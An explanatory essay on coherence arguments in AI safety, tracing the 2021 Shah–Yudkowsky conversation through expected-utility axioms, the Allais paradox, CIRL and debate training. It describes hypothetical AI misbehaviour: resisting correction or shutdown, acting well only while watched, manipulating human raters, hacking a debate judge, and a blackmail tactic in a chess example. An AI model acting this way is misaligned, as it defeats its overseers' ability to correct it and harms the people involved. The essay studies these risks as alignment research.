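# Does human incoherence undercut coherence arguments? The Shah–Yudkowsky exchange

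## Coherence theorems and how humans depart from them

Coherence arguments are arguments in decision theory and AI safety that a powerful AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility, because an agent that acts otherwise will waste things it values. An agent is coherent to the degree that its choices fit one fixed scale of value, weighted by consistent probabilities, as an expected utility maximizer's do. Humans break the rules of expected utility, sometimes in ways that experimenters can produce on demand, yet they are still the most capable agents known before AI. So one may doubt that capability requires coherence.

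That doubt comes up in a November 2021 conversation between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the best-known advocate of coherence arguments in AI safety, and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter. MIRI published the log as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). Their remarks on human incoherence are scattered through a long exchange about how hard it is to build an AI that does what its makers want. Both men take for granted a body of theory that goes back to the 1940s.

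### Expected utility and its axioms

Expected utility is a rule for choosing when the results are uncertain. Write down the possible outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and give each one a number u(x), its utility, for how much the agent wants it. An option is then a lottery, meaning a list of probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, one for each outcome. Its expected utility is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

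EU(p) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

The rule is to take the option with the highest expected utility. Yudkowsky's introductory essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) has an example with fruit. Suppose an apple is worth 1 to you, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5, and someone offers to take your apple and flip a coin, giving you an orange on heads and three plums on tails. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, which is more than the apple, so you should accept. Utility need not be proportional to money, so the formula allows a second million to be worth far less to a person than the first.

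But why choose by this formula and not some other? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in 1947, in an appendix to their book on game theory. They began with bare preferences between lotteries, and asked what those preferences must be like for the formula to describe them. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives the conditions in a slightly later form:

- **Ordering.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them, and the preferences do not run in circles: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
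- **Continuity.** This is a technical condition. Roughly, no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed.
- **Independence.** Suppose the agent prefers p to q. Then it also prefers "p with probability α, otherwise r" to "q with probability α, otherwise r", whatever r is and for every α strictly between 0 and 1. The part that the two options share should make no difference.

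An agent's preferences meet all of these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The zero point and unit of u are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

This result is weaker than it may sound. The agent need not calculate anything or have numbers in its head. The theorem does not specify what the agent should want, or show that breaking the axioms harms it. An agent that violates independence has preferences that the formula does not fit. To conclude that a capable agent will obey the axioms, one has to show that violating them leaves the agent worse off by its own standards.

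### What incoherence costs

A coherence theorem is a result said to show that an agent that does not maximize expected utility can be led into sure losses. These losses usually come from following a dominated strategy, which is one that never does better than some other available strategy and sometimes does worse.

Nate Soares of MIRI, who joined the 2021 conversation, mentioned in passing the example of acting as if two oranges were worth one apple and one apple were worth one orange. He said that letting oneself be corrected looks, at least on the surface, similarly at odds with the patterns of thought that make an agent effective. An agent that started with 64 oranges and traded at these rates would swap them for 32 apples, then swap the apples for 32 oranges. Each trade would look fair to the agent, but it would have lost half its oranges. After six such rounds, it would have one orange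 left.

The first price requires u(apple) = 2·u(orange) and the second requires u(apple) = u(orange), so both can hold only if an orange is worth nothing. This calculation assumes that each further orange is worth as much as the last, but the trades were a mistake even without that assumption. Refusing every trade would have left the agent with 64 oranges, and anyone who likes oranges at all would rather have 64 than one.

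Incoherent decisions can lead to a sure loss even when nobody is exploiting them. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as he can on a fixed budget. If he pays $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one child but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three people, he could save more lives by moving the money. Unless his decisions fit some consistent price per life, he saves fewer people than he could have, setting aside complications with options too large for the remaining budget. Yudkowsky took the example from a 2000 experiment in which most participants were angry at the administrator for even weighing a child's life against money.

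A footnote in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes examples like these as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, rather than proofs. For an actual theorem, Yudkowsky points to the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald. Whether any theorem establishes the general claim is disputed, and one critique is titled *There are no coherence theorems*.

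### The step from theorems to AI

Yudkowsky extends the argument about sure losses to machines in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article for Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of mathematics and AI alignment. The article starts from the observation that many processes weed out waste. An agent that prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose may pay $50 for each taxi ride and end up where it began, $150 poorer. Reinforcement training and natural selection would work against this habit, the AI's programmers would want to fix it, and the agent itself might notice the missing money and change its behavior. All of this can happen without anyone knowing an axiom of decision theory, as long as the particular loss registers as a loss.

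The second half of the argument compares the agent with the people watching it. Perfect coherence takes more computation than any real reasoner has. An agent might give a mathematical theorem a modest probability, then give a higher probability to the theorem and a lemma together, because thinking of the lemma showed it how a proof could go. This breaks the rules of probability, since two claims together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. Some such violations will survive in any agent. But if humans can predict a violation, doing so takes relatively little computation, so a much more powerful agent could have predicted it too. If the violation did real damage, the agent or its training would already have removed it. Humans should therefore not expect to predict a specific large incoherence in a highly optimized agent, and it will appear coherent to them.

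This conclusion is narrower than "intelligent agents are coherent". It concerns how an agent looks to weaker observers, and it holds only other things being equal. Arbital's article lists several ways around it:

- Some incoherence may do no harm, in which case nothing would bother to remove it.
- A training process might produce a very capable agent while reliably overlooking one kind of inconsistency. The agent would then also have to tolerate that inconsistency in itself.
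- Someone might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a great deal of hardware, and prevent it from revising itself.
- There could be a better theory of decision than expected utility that nobody has found yet.

The article also grants that getting people to state inconsistent preferences "isn't hard", and economists regularly do it in the laboratory. This does little to weaken the argument if humans are only lightly optimized, because the article describes a path "from incoherent non-advanced agents to coherent advanced agents" and people could be somewhere along it. It would weaken the argument more if humans were well optimized and still inconsistent. How inconsistent they are is partly a matter of measurement, and the best-studied case is the Allais paradox.

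### The Allais choices

In 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais put two questions to the defenders of expected utility. He published them in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque* (Allais, 1953). The amounts are in millions of francs.

| | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | A: 100 for certain | B: 500 with probability 0.10; 100 with probability 0.89; nothing with probability 0.01 |
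| Second choice | C: 100 with probability 0.11; nothing with probability 0.89 | D: 500 with probability 0.10; nothing with probability 0.90 |

Many people pick A in the first choice and D in the second. In the first, they don't want to give up a certain fortune for a gamble with a 1% chance of getting nothing. In the second, they will probably get nothing either way, and a 10% chance of winning feels much the same as an 11% chance, so they choose the larger prize.

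No utility function fits that pair of choices. Preferring A to B means

u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100) + 0.01·u(0)

and preferring D to C means

0.11·u(100) + 0.89·u(0) < 0.10·u(500) + 0.90·u(0).

Subtracting 0.89·u(100) from both sides of the first line gives 0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0). Subtracting 0.89·u(0) from both sides of the second gives 0.11·u(100) < 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0). These contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. Caution alone doesn't cause the contradiction, since a cautious maximizer can take A and C, and a bold one can take B and D.

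Mongin shows why independence is the axiom to blame. Let L be a lottery that pays 500 with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. In both questions, the agent has a 0.11 probability of getting what it chose, which is either 100 for certain (in A and C) or the lottery L (in B and D). With probability 0.89 it gets a fixed outcome regardless of its choice, which is 100 in the first question and nothing in the second. By independence, the fixed outcome is irrelevant, so anyone who takes A should also take C. The reasoning also assumes that people treat a two-stage lottery as equal to the one-stage lottery with the same overall odds.

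Yudkowsky turns a variant of the paradox into a sure loss. A person prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. She is offered a coin flip that pays nothing on heads. On tails, she gets either the certain $1 million or the 90% chance of $5 million, depending on the position of a switch, which starts on the $1 million. Before the flip, she is choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, she is choosing between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so she pays another penny to move it back. If she had left the switch alone, she would have the same $1 million and two more cents. The trap works if she takes each offer without planning for the next one.

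Allais would not have accepted that these choices are mistakes. By Mongin's account, he meant the paradox as an argument about the "rational man", not about how real people behave, and he thought very prudent people could reasonably choose A and D. He argued this at a conference in Paris in 1952 against an American school led by Paul Samuelson and Leonard Savage. Economists did not come to treat the paradox mainly as an experimental refutation until the late 1970s. The older reading matters here because an agent that endorses its own choices on reflection has no motive to train itself out of them. In reply, Yudkowsky grants that someone may value the feeling of being sure, and that this value does not fit the formalism, but he doubts that a minute of comfort is worth giving up a good chance at another $4 million.

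Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalyzed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It appears readily when prizes are very large and hypothetical. In a 1989 experiment that kept close to the original questions, 44% of 236 participants made the Allais choices, 7% made the opposite error (B with C), and half were consistent. The pattern can nearly vanish when prizes are small. Blavatskyy and colleagues cite a laboratory study with small prizes in which 4 of 79 people violated expected utility in either direction when the prizes were hypothetical, and 6 of 74 did when they were real.

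People also make the Allais choices less often when experimenters describe the gambles in two stages, which makes the shared part easy to see. That fits Arbital's idea that agents drop the inconsistencies they can see, though the two-stage description may only make the question easier. In other designs, B with C becomes more common than A with D. This doesn't support expected utility either, because B with C also violates independence.

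So people are less inconsistent about gambles than is commonly thought. When Allais choices involve small sums and are presented clearly, a large majority can look like expected utility maximizers. The inconsistency is strongest for imagined fortunes, which people also have the least practice choosing between. However, the Allais questions test only one axiom, so consistent answers to them are not evidence against circular preferences or the failure to put a price on lives.

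### Two different objections

In 2018 Shah published an objection to coherence arguments that does not depend on human failings. For any system, one can define a utility function that gives 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to everything else, and the system maximizes that function perfectly. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, uses his example of a robot that only twitches, which perfectly maximizes the utility of twitching just as it does, even though it has no plans. Since every possible behavior passes this test, coherence alone predicts nothing about behavior and does not imply that an AI will pursue goals. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) found Shah broadly right but the issue more complex than he had presented it. A natural reply to Shah is to restrict what utility may depend on. If it may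 depend only on the fruit an agent ends up with, and more fruit is better, then no utility function makes it optimal for the trader to go from 64 oranges to one, so coherence does rule out some behavior. But this restriction adds a premise about what the agent cares about. The premise may well be true of AI systems that people train to bring about results, but it has to be supported by facts about the training, since the axioms do not contain it.

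The objection from humans accepts that coherence is a real constraint but denies that capable agents must meet it. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues that strong coherence is absent from humans and all other animals, and that deep learning seems unlikely to produce it. This objection assumes a restriction on what utility may depend on. Under Shah's 2018 construction, a person who picks A over B and D over C is coherent, because one can write down a utility function that rewards those choices. She is incoherent only if utility must depend on the money she receives. The two objections therefore cannot both apply in full to the same version of the argument. In November 2021, Shah expressed a doubt closer to the objection from humans. He told Yudkowsky that he did not really believe that an artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, must be very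 coherent in a way that would stop it from accepting correction.

Humans are strong evidence against the simple claim that capability requires coherence. People built cities and sent rockets to the Moon even though economists can easily show that their preferences are inconsistent. Humans are weaker evidence against Arbital's argument, which concerns agents far more optimized than their observers, because no human is that much more optimized than other humans. The objection extends to such agents only if whatever lets people be both capable and inconsistent would still work in a much more capable mind.

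## What Shah and Yudkowsky said about coherence

Shah and Yudkowsky conversed in writing, mostly on the chat platform Discord. MIRI dates the conversation to 6–14 November 2021 and put it last in a series. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had debated Yudkowsky earlier in the series, also took part. MIRI published the log on 28 February 2022 and then opened the whole series to public questions in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022). Human incoherence came up as Shah tried to find out why Yudkowsky was so confident that advanced AI would end in catastrophe.

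### Common ground

On 6 November, before the chat began, Shah emailed Yudkowsky and Ngo a draft newsletter item about their debate. The draft ended with his own opinion, which opened with his "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major source of danger. Consequentialist reasoning here means choosing actions by forecasting their results and searching for those that bring about a target, and has little to do with ethics. Shah accepted that plans with a very large effect on the world require this reasoning, and he expected people to build AI systems that produce such plans.

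Shah disagreed about the goal the reasoning would be directed at. He wrote that it is frightening only if directed at a bad goal, and he saw a real chance that the goal would be good enough to avoid an existential catastrophe without much effort from anyone. He also expected AI systems to develop this reasoning gradually, as their rules of thumb became less and less shallow, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

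Given this agreement, Shah could use the example of humans to argue only that an agent can plan very well and still fall short of full coherence, or that it can be fairly coherent and still let people correct it. He could not argue that a powerful AI will act only from habit and never plan ahead.

### Plans that lase

Shah and Soares often spoke of "plans that lase". The image comes from a September 2021 discussion between Ngo and Yudkowsky about what makes reasoning effective. In a laser, the light waves are in step and add up to a narrow beam. Yudkowsky said successful reasoning is similar because the pieces all point in the same direction, even though no mechanism enforces the overall order at every point.

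Soares wrote the idea up a few days later. A plan that reliably brings about an unlikely result has to consist of actions that support each other, and it has to correct itself when something gets in the way. A plan that trades five oranges for two apples and then two apples for four oranges loses an orange because its parts work against each other. On Yudkowsky's view, as Soares understood it, a plan avoids working against itself exactly to the extent that it is consequentialist. The theorems don't specify the plan's goal, which could be anything.

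Soares then used the laser to explain why powerful planning conflicts with corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets its operators correct it or shut it down even if they built it wrongly. A plan that hits a distant target must refocus the beam when there is fog and redirect it when there are mirrors. Operators who shut the AI down are like the fog, and operators who change its aim are like the mirrors. They want a plan that gets past every obstacle except the ones they create. Yudkowsky called this a good analogy. Neither thought such a plan was impossible. Soares wrote that someone who understood minds well enough could build one that always fails in one particular way, but that ordinary training would not produce this by default.

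Ngo put the objection from humans more directly in September than Shah did in November. He argued that agents at roughly human level have many oddities that don't fit Yudkowsky's picture, so the first superhuman AIs might have them too. Yudkowsky answered that "humans are broken things". He said that if creatures with worse minds than ours could build computers, the conversation would be happening at their level of intelligence instead. On this view, humans are about the least capable beings that can build a technological civilization, so their flaws are poor evidence about minds well above them. He also thought the oddities already start to fade in the most capable people, and gave von Neumann as an example because he helped develop the theory of utility functions. But von Neumann is a single case, and someone can know the theory without having consistent preferences.

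On 7 November, Shah said that when he tried to think in MIRI's terms, he treated expected utility maximization, plans that lase and "simple and useful patterns of optimization" as roughly the same thing. He worried that he was missing a distinction. Soares replied that he also believed them to be "basically equivalent". But he added that people had so often misunderstood "utility maximization" and "coherence" that he would object if someone merged the terms and then refuted only a narrow version.

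The equivalence overlooks a difference in scope, though. Soares's notes are about whether the parts of one plan fit together, while expected utility is a standard for all of an agent's choices. An engineer who would make the Allais choices can still design a bridge that stands. Inferring that an agent maximizes expected utility because the parts of each plan fit together requires the further claim that its many plans also fit with one another.

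### A coherent agent that is unsure of its goal

Shah's first move against the conflict between coherence and corrigibility did not involve human failings at all. He offered an example of a coherent agent that accepts many corrections: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a design in which the AI does not know the goal it is meant to maximize and treats human behavior as evidence about it. If θ stands for a possible goal, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

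Σ P(θ | what it has observed) · U(a, θ), summed over all the θ it considers possible.

This is ordinary expected utility, except that the agent's uncertainty about the facts includes uncertainty about its goal. Shah pointed out that such an agent asks useful questions, is careful about irreversible steps while it is unsure, and prefers actions that are good under most of its guesses about the goal.

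For example, suppose a gardening robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner wants an old tree felled. Felling the tree is worth 10 if she wants it gone and −100 if she wants to keep it. Leaving it alone is worth 0, and asking her first subtracts 1. Felling it at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34. Asking and then doing as she says has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, so the robot asks. If it instead started cutting without asking and she shouted "stop", it would treat the shout as evidence too. Suppose she always shouts if she wants to keep the tree, and shouts by mistake 5% of the time if she wants it gone. The shout then lowers the probability that she wants it gone from 60% to about 7%, so the robot stops cutting.

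But by the same arithmetic, once the robot is more than 99% sure, it does better to fell the tree without asking. If it is 99.99% sure when she shouts, it is still 99.8% sure afterwards, so it keeps cutting.

Shah had agreed from the start that a CIRL agent would not let people shut it down, but he said that by the time it stopped deferring, it should have learned what they want. Yudkowsky replied that this works only if the AI starts with the right assumptions about how human behavior reflects human goals, and nobody knows how to write those down. Corrigibility is unnecessary if the assumptions are right, but if they are wrong, the AI can become 99.99% sure of something false. Soares said that the point of corrigibility is to survive the mistakes people will make on their first attempt. He added that one sign a CIRL agent lacks corrigibility is that it does not accept corrections when it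 is old and strong.

Yudkowsky thought coherence was the reason CIRL failed. An agent that updates an uncertain utility function has no circular preferences and makes no incoherent bets, "so, of course, it is antithetical in its intrinsic nature to corrigibility". Soares described MIRI's attempts to reconcile coherence with corrigibility. Some of the resulting designs had an incentive to persuade people to shut them down, some would bet at unreasonable odds that nobody would, and some were not corrigible at all. He said MIRI had hoped to show that the conflict was only superficial, and had failed. These failures are evidence that the combination is hard to find, but they don't prove that it doesn't exist.

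Shah realized that he had been using "corrigibility" in a different sense, to describe an AI that works out what people want instead of following a goal they have spelled out. He kept only the weaker claim, which everyone accepted, that expected utility maximization does not rule out an agent that learns what is good. He could still resist Yudkowsky's conclusion by doubting that an AGI would be so coherent.

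### The doubt of 13 November

Shah expressed that doubt six days later, in an aside during a discussion of whether an AI trained on human ratings would learn the standard the raters were using. He thought it might come close enough, but gave a bigger reason for his relative optimism: "I don't really buy that AGI must be very coherent", at least not in a way that would prevent corrigibility from working. He offered to discuss this, and in the same message asked why a human working with an AI could not supervise another AI. Yudkowsky took up the question about supervision and asked for a concrete version. They went on to talk about training AIs by having them debate each other, and neither came back to Shah's offer to discuss coherence.

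*Shah and Yudkowsky* contains no defense of the doubt and no direct rebuttal of it. Shah did not mention humans when he expressed it, so the link to human incoherence is an inference from what the two men said later that day.

### Why scientists do not seize the world

Later on 13 November, Yudkowsky argued that a language model would need some inner process that does science in order to predict human writing about science. He also argued that humans do science in a goal-directed way, setting out to predict something and then working backward from that goal and forward from their hypotheses. Shah agreed that an AGI would do something similar. He then asked what he called a potentially dumb question: if doing science involves dangerous goal-directed optimization, why don't human scientists try to take over the world to do the best possible science? One possible answer is that they aren't smart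 enough, but Shah thought most people wouldn't want to do this even if they were smarter.

Yudkowsky gave four answers, which he also called dumb:

- Even smart people are not very smart compared with other people, so they don't have the option of taking over the world.
- Most people who use science could not have invented it. Francis Bacon, whom Yudkowsky credits with inventing it, did want to take over the world with it.
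- Groups with more engineering did take over large parts of the world from groups with less.
- People who are smart enough do try to use science and engineering to take control of the whole future, and Yudkowsky offered himself as a typical specimen.

The history of conquest is good evidence that people often use a large technical advantage when they have one, but not that they use it for the sake of science. Shah made this point about the last answer, saying that whatever drives Yudkowsky's ambitions is a different goal from the goal of prediction he has while doing science.

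Yudkowsky then wondered whether Shah was really asking why people who do science for the sake of other goals don't "stomp on" those other goals along the way. Shah said that wasn't quite his question, but he would be interested in the answer. Yudkowsky's answer is the nearest thing in the log to a reply about human incoherence. He said that people "do stomp on themselves to the extent that they're stupid". To the extent that they are smart, he said, pursuing one thing as a means to another has a natural structure that is simple, generalizes and "obeys all the coherence theorems". He added that groups often can't do this because their knowledge and motives are split among their members.

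An ordinary example shows the simplicity he had in mind. Someone earns money to support her family. Many ways of earning money would hurt the family, such as gambling with the house or taking a job that keeps her away for years, and no list of them would ever be complete. But she can identify all of them if she has a decent understanding of the world and asks whether earning money in a given way will help her family.

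If Yudkowsky is right, humans are not a counterexample to the link between power and coherence, because they succeed where their actions fit together and lose out where they don't. But unless we can measure coherence without looking at how well the agent did, this explanation fits almost any case, since one can always attribute a success to coherence and a failure to the lack of it.

### Many drives in one mind

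Shah was asking about final goals. He said humans show that an agent can have the goal of predicting something without ultimately wanting that, so one also has to ask what the AI ultimately wants. Yudkowsky said a system might predict well because doing so serves some unrelated final goal, or it might be like humans, who serve their genetic fitness by pursuing dozens of smaller goals that added up to fitness in the environment where they evolved.

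He thought that a system could also pass from the second condition to the first. A small mind might start with 66 separate drives, each a fragment of the goal of predicting well. As it grew, these would merge into a single utility function. Good prediction would no longer maximize that function, and the AI might best maximize it by transforming the universe. It would keep predicting well as long as it expected people to check. In this picture, a human is a mind at an early stage, when inconsistency is to be expected.

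Yudkowsky did not explain on 13 November why the drives would cohere, but he had given part of a reason before. On 6 November, he said that corrigibility goes against whatever lets the fragments of optimization inside a trained system "coherently mix" into the part that generalizes to do powerful things. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he had argued that difficult problems contain many subproblems, and that an easy way to solve them all is to use patterns that overlap and fit together. He thought a training process would often find these patterns before it found a separate solution to each subproblem. He also argued that an agent optimized for hard enough tasks has to stop "stepping on [its] own feet".

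This is a plausible account of how an agent's skills become unified, but it is less convincing about what the agent wants. One general ability to plan can serve 66 drives in turn, just as a person can use the same good sense to plan a dinner and a career. To get a single utility function, one has to add that the drives compete for limited resources, so a mind that trades them off inconsistently ends up with less of everything, like the hospital administrator with no consistent price per life. Yudkowsky made that argument in 2017 but did not repeat it here.

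### Moon rockets and biased raters

In his last message, on 14 November, Shah returned to the subject of goals. He was willing to assume that a powerful AI would work backward from a goal and could cause a catastrophe if it wanted to. He asked why the goal would be bad, and complained that the answers he got often assumed a bad goal from the outset. Yudkowsky replied on 21 February 2022, a week before the log of their exchange appeared.

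His first reason was the example of humans. Natural selection optimized people for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how well they and their relatives pass on their genes. Fitness was the outer objective, the score that training optimizes, as opposed to the goals the trained system ends up with. Then people "one day started building Moon rockets" without caring much about maximizing their fitness. Their abilities carried over to conditions far from those in which they evolved, but the match between their goals and the outer objective carried over much less.

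The example supports a claim about which goals a capable agent has. It gives little support to the claim that capable agents are coherent, and if anything counts slightly against it, because the people who reached the Moon had many conflicting drives and had not become maximizers of anything. Yudkowsky could correctly reply that the rocket flew because thousands of engineers made their plans fit together. But that is coherence in a project, and the engineers could still have been as inconsistent as anyone else in the rest of their lives.

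His second reason was that human inconsistency is part of the problem. When people rate events as good or bad, their ratings reflect well-known biases, such as treating losses differently from gains. An AI that learns exactly how the ratings are produced will also learn these errors. It will correctly conclude that it can get higher ratings by manipulating the raters or taking control of the ratings.

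### The argument in steps

Nobody in the log set the dispute out in order, and Yudkowsky had objected by email when Shah described one line of reasoning as his "main argument", because he had fitted it to Ngo's questions. What follows is a reconstruction. The objection from humans runs:

1. Humans are highly capable. They do science and have sent people to the Moon.
2. Humans are not very coherent.
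3. So an agent can be highly capable without being very coherent.
4. The same can be true of an AGI, even one that carries out plans with a very large effect on the world. **Yudkowsky denies this step.**
5. So an AGI need not be coherent in a way that would defeat corrigibility.

The reply runs:

6. Human plans work to the extent that their parts fit together as a coherent agent's would.
7. Plans with a very large effect on the world need more of this fit than humans achieve.
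8. By default, training that produces the ability to make such plans also produces a mind whose drives fit together. **Shah may be denying this step.**
9. By default, a mind as coherent as that treats correction as an obstacle. **Shah may be denying this step instead.**
10. So an AGI will resist correction by default.

Shah's remark of 13 November does not make clear which step he rejects. He may have meant that an AGI will not become so coherent, or that it will, but in a way that still allows correction.

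If he meant that an AGI will not become so coherent, humans are relevant evidence, since they plan well even though their drives conflict. Yudkowsky would probably ask for the mechanism. He compared optimists about alignment to alchemists who hope for a metal that shines like gold, is as hard as steel and heals like flesh. They can keep hoping as long as they don't know what produces each property. Hoping for an AI as capable as a scientist and as easy to correct as a pocket calculator could be similar. Shah said a related question might be a crux for him, namely whether to trust arguments about inner mechanisms more than arguments about what training selects for.

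If Shah meant that a coherent AGI could still accept correction, the example of humans supports him much less, because humans are inconsistent without being corrigible. Yudkowsky said this of himself on 6 November. He later added that he could behave corrigibly toward aliens whose values he rejected if someone paid him enough, but otherwise would not want to. An AI's inconsistencies would have to be in just the right place for it to accept correction and still plan well about everything else. Ngo had suggested in September that developers might push an AI's departures from coherence in a chosen direction during training. Yudkowsky replied then that people who wish for particular human quirks in an AI may be "very out of luck", even if they try to train for them.

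## Whether human-like goal pursuit could scale

Shah put the argument from humans most plainly in the public comments under the published log. He was defending a story he had told Yudkowsky, in which developers train AI systems by debate and no catastrophe follows. In debate training, AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a judge rewards whichever argues better. Shah said the AIs in his story were not "trying" to win in the strong sense that would include taking over the world to do so. He did not think humans try in that sense either. Humans are still very capable, and it did not seem crazy to him that AI systems could continue to work the same way.

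This doubt is different from the one about Allais choices. A debater who never thinks of seizing the television station has left some plans out of consideration, but she has not violated an axiom. Narrow search is still related to incoherence, because it makes an agent miss trades between different parts of its life. A hospital administrator might rank every transplant perfectly but never think to compare transplants with dialysis machines, and so save fewer lives than he could.

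### Choosing thoughts by their results

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, began with a dilemma. If the debaters plan by working out which actions would make them win, they will very likely think of breaking out of their computer and hacking the judge or the other debater. If they don't plan this way, they will be too weak to do anything pivotal, MIRI's term for changing the world enough that no careless developer can later destroy it.

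He based this on an idea he calls "RL-on-thoughts". In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that led to reward. The actions are usually moves in a game or motions of a robot, but they can also be thoughts. A mathematician stuck on a proof can work through a small case, look for a counterexample or go back to an old theorem that resembles this one. None of these thoughts solves the problem immediately, and nobody can tell her which one will help, so she has to judge where each is likely to lead from what she has learned about which kinds of thought help. If discovery always requires this, an AI that makes discoveries already selects its thoughts by their results. The same process can select thoughts about things other than mathematics, including the thought of influencing the judge.

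Shah did not see why an AI that was not trying in the strong sense had to be weak. Byrnes conceded that he had offered a false choice, since an AI could also try to win while respecting the spirit of the debate rules. He still held that a sufficiently capable AI must be trying to do *something*. That claim is plausible, but it applies equally to human scientists, who also choose their thoughts by results but rarely hack anyone. So RL-on-thoughts alone cannot explain why an AI would go further than people do in pursuing its goals.

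### Four ways to answer a slogan

Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought that "trying" came in degrees. He imagined himself in a televised debate on gun control with a $1,000 prize, facing an opponent who has just said that guns don't kill people, people do. He described four ways he might respond:

1. He is sick of the slogan and blurts out an insult before he can stop himself.
2. He remembers the prize and takes a breath. The judge is conservative, so he looks for an argument that would persuade a conservative. He drops one idea because it would help his opponent, catches his mind wandering, and settles on the point that a gun makes it likelier that someone kills in a fit of passion.
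3. He wonders why he is bothering with $1,000 when he could hijack the broadcast to advertise his business, or make a deal with his opponent or the producers.
4. He has no time for the question because he is building a Dyson swarm, a vast array of collectors around the Sun, to get the energy to make the future go well.

Bensinger said that in every case but the first, he is searching for strategies that will get him what he wants. The cases differ in how wide a range of strategies he considers and how efficiently he finds the best ones. Even the insult takes some search, because his brain has to come up with the words. So if an AI needs to search at all, it is hard to say what would limit its search to the level of the debater looking for a good argument.

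Shah agreed that the cases lie on a continuum but said this did not affect his point. As he understood Yudkowsky, getting the risk of extinction below 50% would require an AI at the far end of that continuum, and Shah did not see why.

Bensinger's examples also change the goal along with the range of strategies. The man who thinks of hijacking the broadcast still wants money and has noticed more ways to get it, while the man with the Dyson swarm doesn't care about the $1,000 at all. Someone who wanted only to win this debate would build a Dyson swarm only if that helped him win. So the examples don't show that a wider search brings larger ambitions, though they make it easy to imagine.

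Bensinger asked how Shah proposed to limit an AI's range of strategies or the quality of its search. One suggestion in the thread was quantilization, in which a system picks at random from, say, the best 1% of a set of ordinary plans instead of taking the best plan it can find. Shah himself proposed no limit. In his story, developers just scale up debate, without tools for inspecting the AI's inner workings. The AIs happen to become capable enough to set up stable regulation of AI, or to solve alignment better than any human researcher could, before they start to search without restriction.

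### Why one human is not enough

A commenter called dxu gave the best reply to this. Shah is a human who searches the way the careful debater does, and he can't set up a stable regime for governing AI or do alignment research better than every human researcher. That level of search is therefore not enough for the feats in his story, and a system that can perform them must contain a stronger search. If the search is what makes a system dangerous, putting it inside something that only answers questions doesn't help.

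Yudkowsky had made a similar point by email before the chat. In Shah and Yudkowsky, he says AI systems that do better alignment research are dangerous, however they do it, because the work itself is "lethally powerful". He compares wanting a system that is weak enough to be safe but does work strong enough to save the world to "asking for nonwet water". Ngo objected in the same emails that humans are general intelligences too, and that he did not think every AGI could destroy the world.

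Dxu's argument shows that a single human falls short, which Shah accepted, but not what has to be added. A system could outdo one human by considering more kinds of plan, but also by working faster or by running as thousands of copies. No engineer could have reached the Moon alone, and the people in the organization that did it each looked for plans within a fairly narrow job.

When someone proposes a modest use of AGI, Yudkowsky often tests the idea by answering that humans should start on it now. He told Shah that if help with reviewing the literature were enough to save the world, people should be trying to spend at least $50 million on it today. This test works well against literature reviews but less well against a large number of fast copies, because no amount of money could get a century of ordinary research done by next year.

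Shah, by contrast, found it plausible that AI systems would improve mostly by searching more efficiently, with better intuitions and rules of thumb, and much less by considering a wider range of plans. In an example he used elsewhere in the thread, a person reaches into a transparent pipe and takes out a sandwich without comparing any plans, at least consciously, while some monkeys may have to try several ways of getting it. (Shah took this from a video and did not vouch for it.) The person does at least as well with less search because intuition replaces some of it.

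Dxu had objected that a reflex-like system stops being reflex-like as it scales up, moving from blurting to arguing, then to hijacking the broadcast, and eventually to the Dyson swarm. Shah replied that Dxu was using "reflex-like" to describe actions, while he meant the thinking that produces them. He thought that reflex-like systems, scaled up far enough, could cause human extinction, but he expected deliberate planning to come first because it is a more efficient way to get hard things done.

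### Better chess or a wider game

Chess makes it possible to separate efficiency from range. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves. A program that examines every line of play four moves deep, counting both sides' moves, looks at 35⁴ lines, or about 1.5 million. At eight moves deep it would have to look at 35⁸, or about 2.3 trillion. But a program can abandon a line as soon as it finds a reply that refutes it. In the ideal case, where it always tries the best move first, looking eight moves ahead takes only about

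2 × 35⁴ ≈ 3 million lines.

For twice the original work, the program sees twice as far. It plays much better, yet it still chooses from the same 35 moves.

The adviser could also choose what its player says to the opponent. In a related discussion, one commenter imagined an adviser that tells the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realizes that the player knows about an affair and will reveal it if the grandmaster wins, so he tries to lose gracefully. This plan takes almost no chess skill and works in any position, but better search among legal moves would never have produced it.

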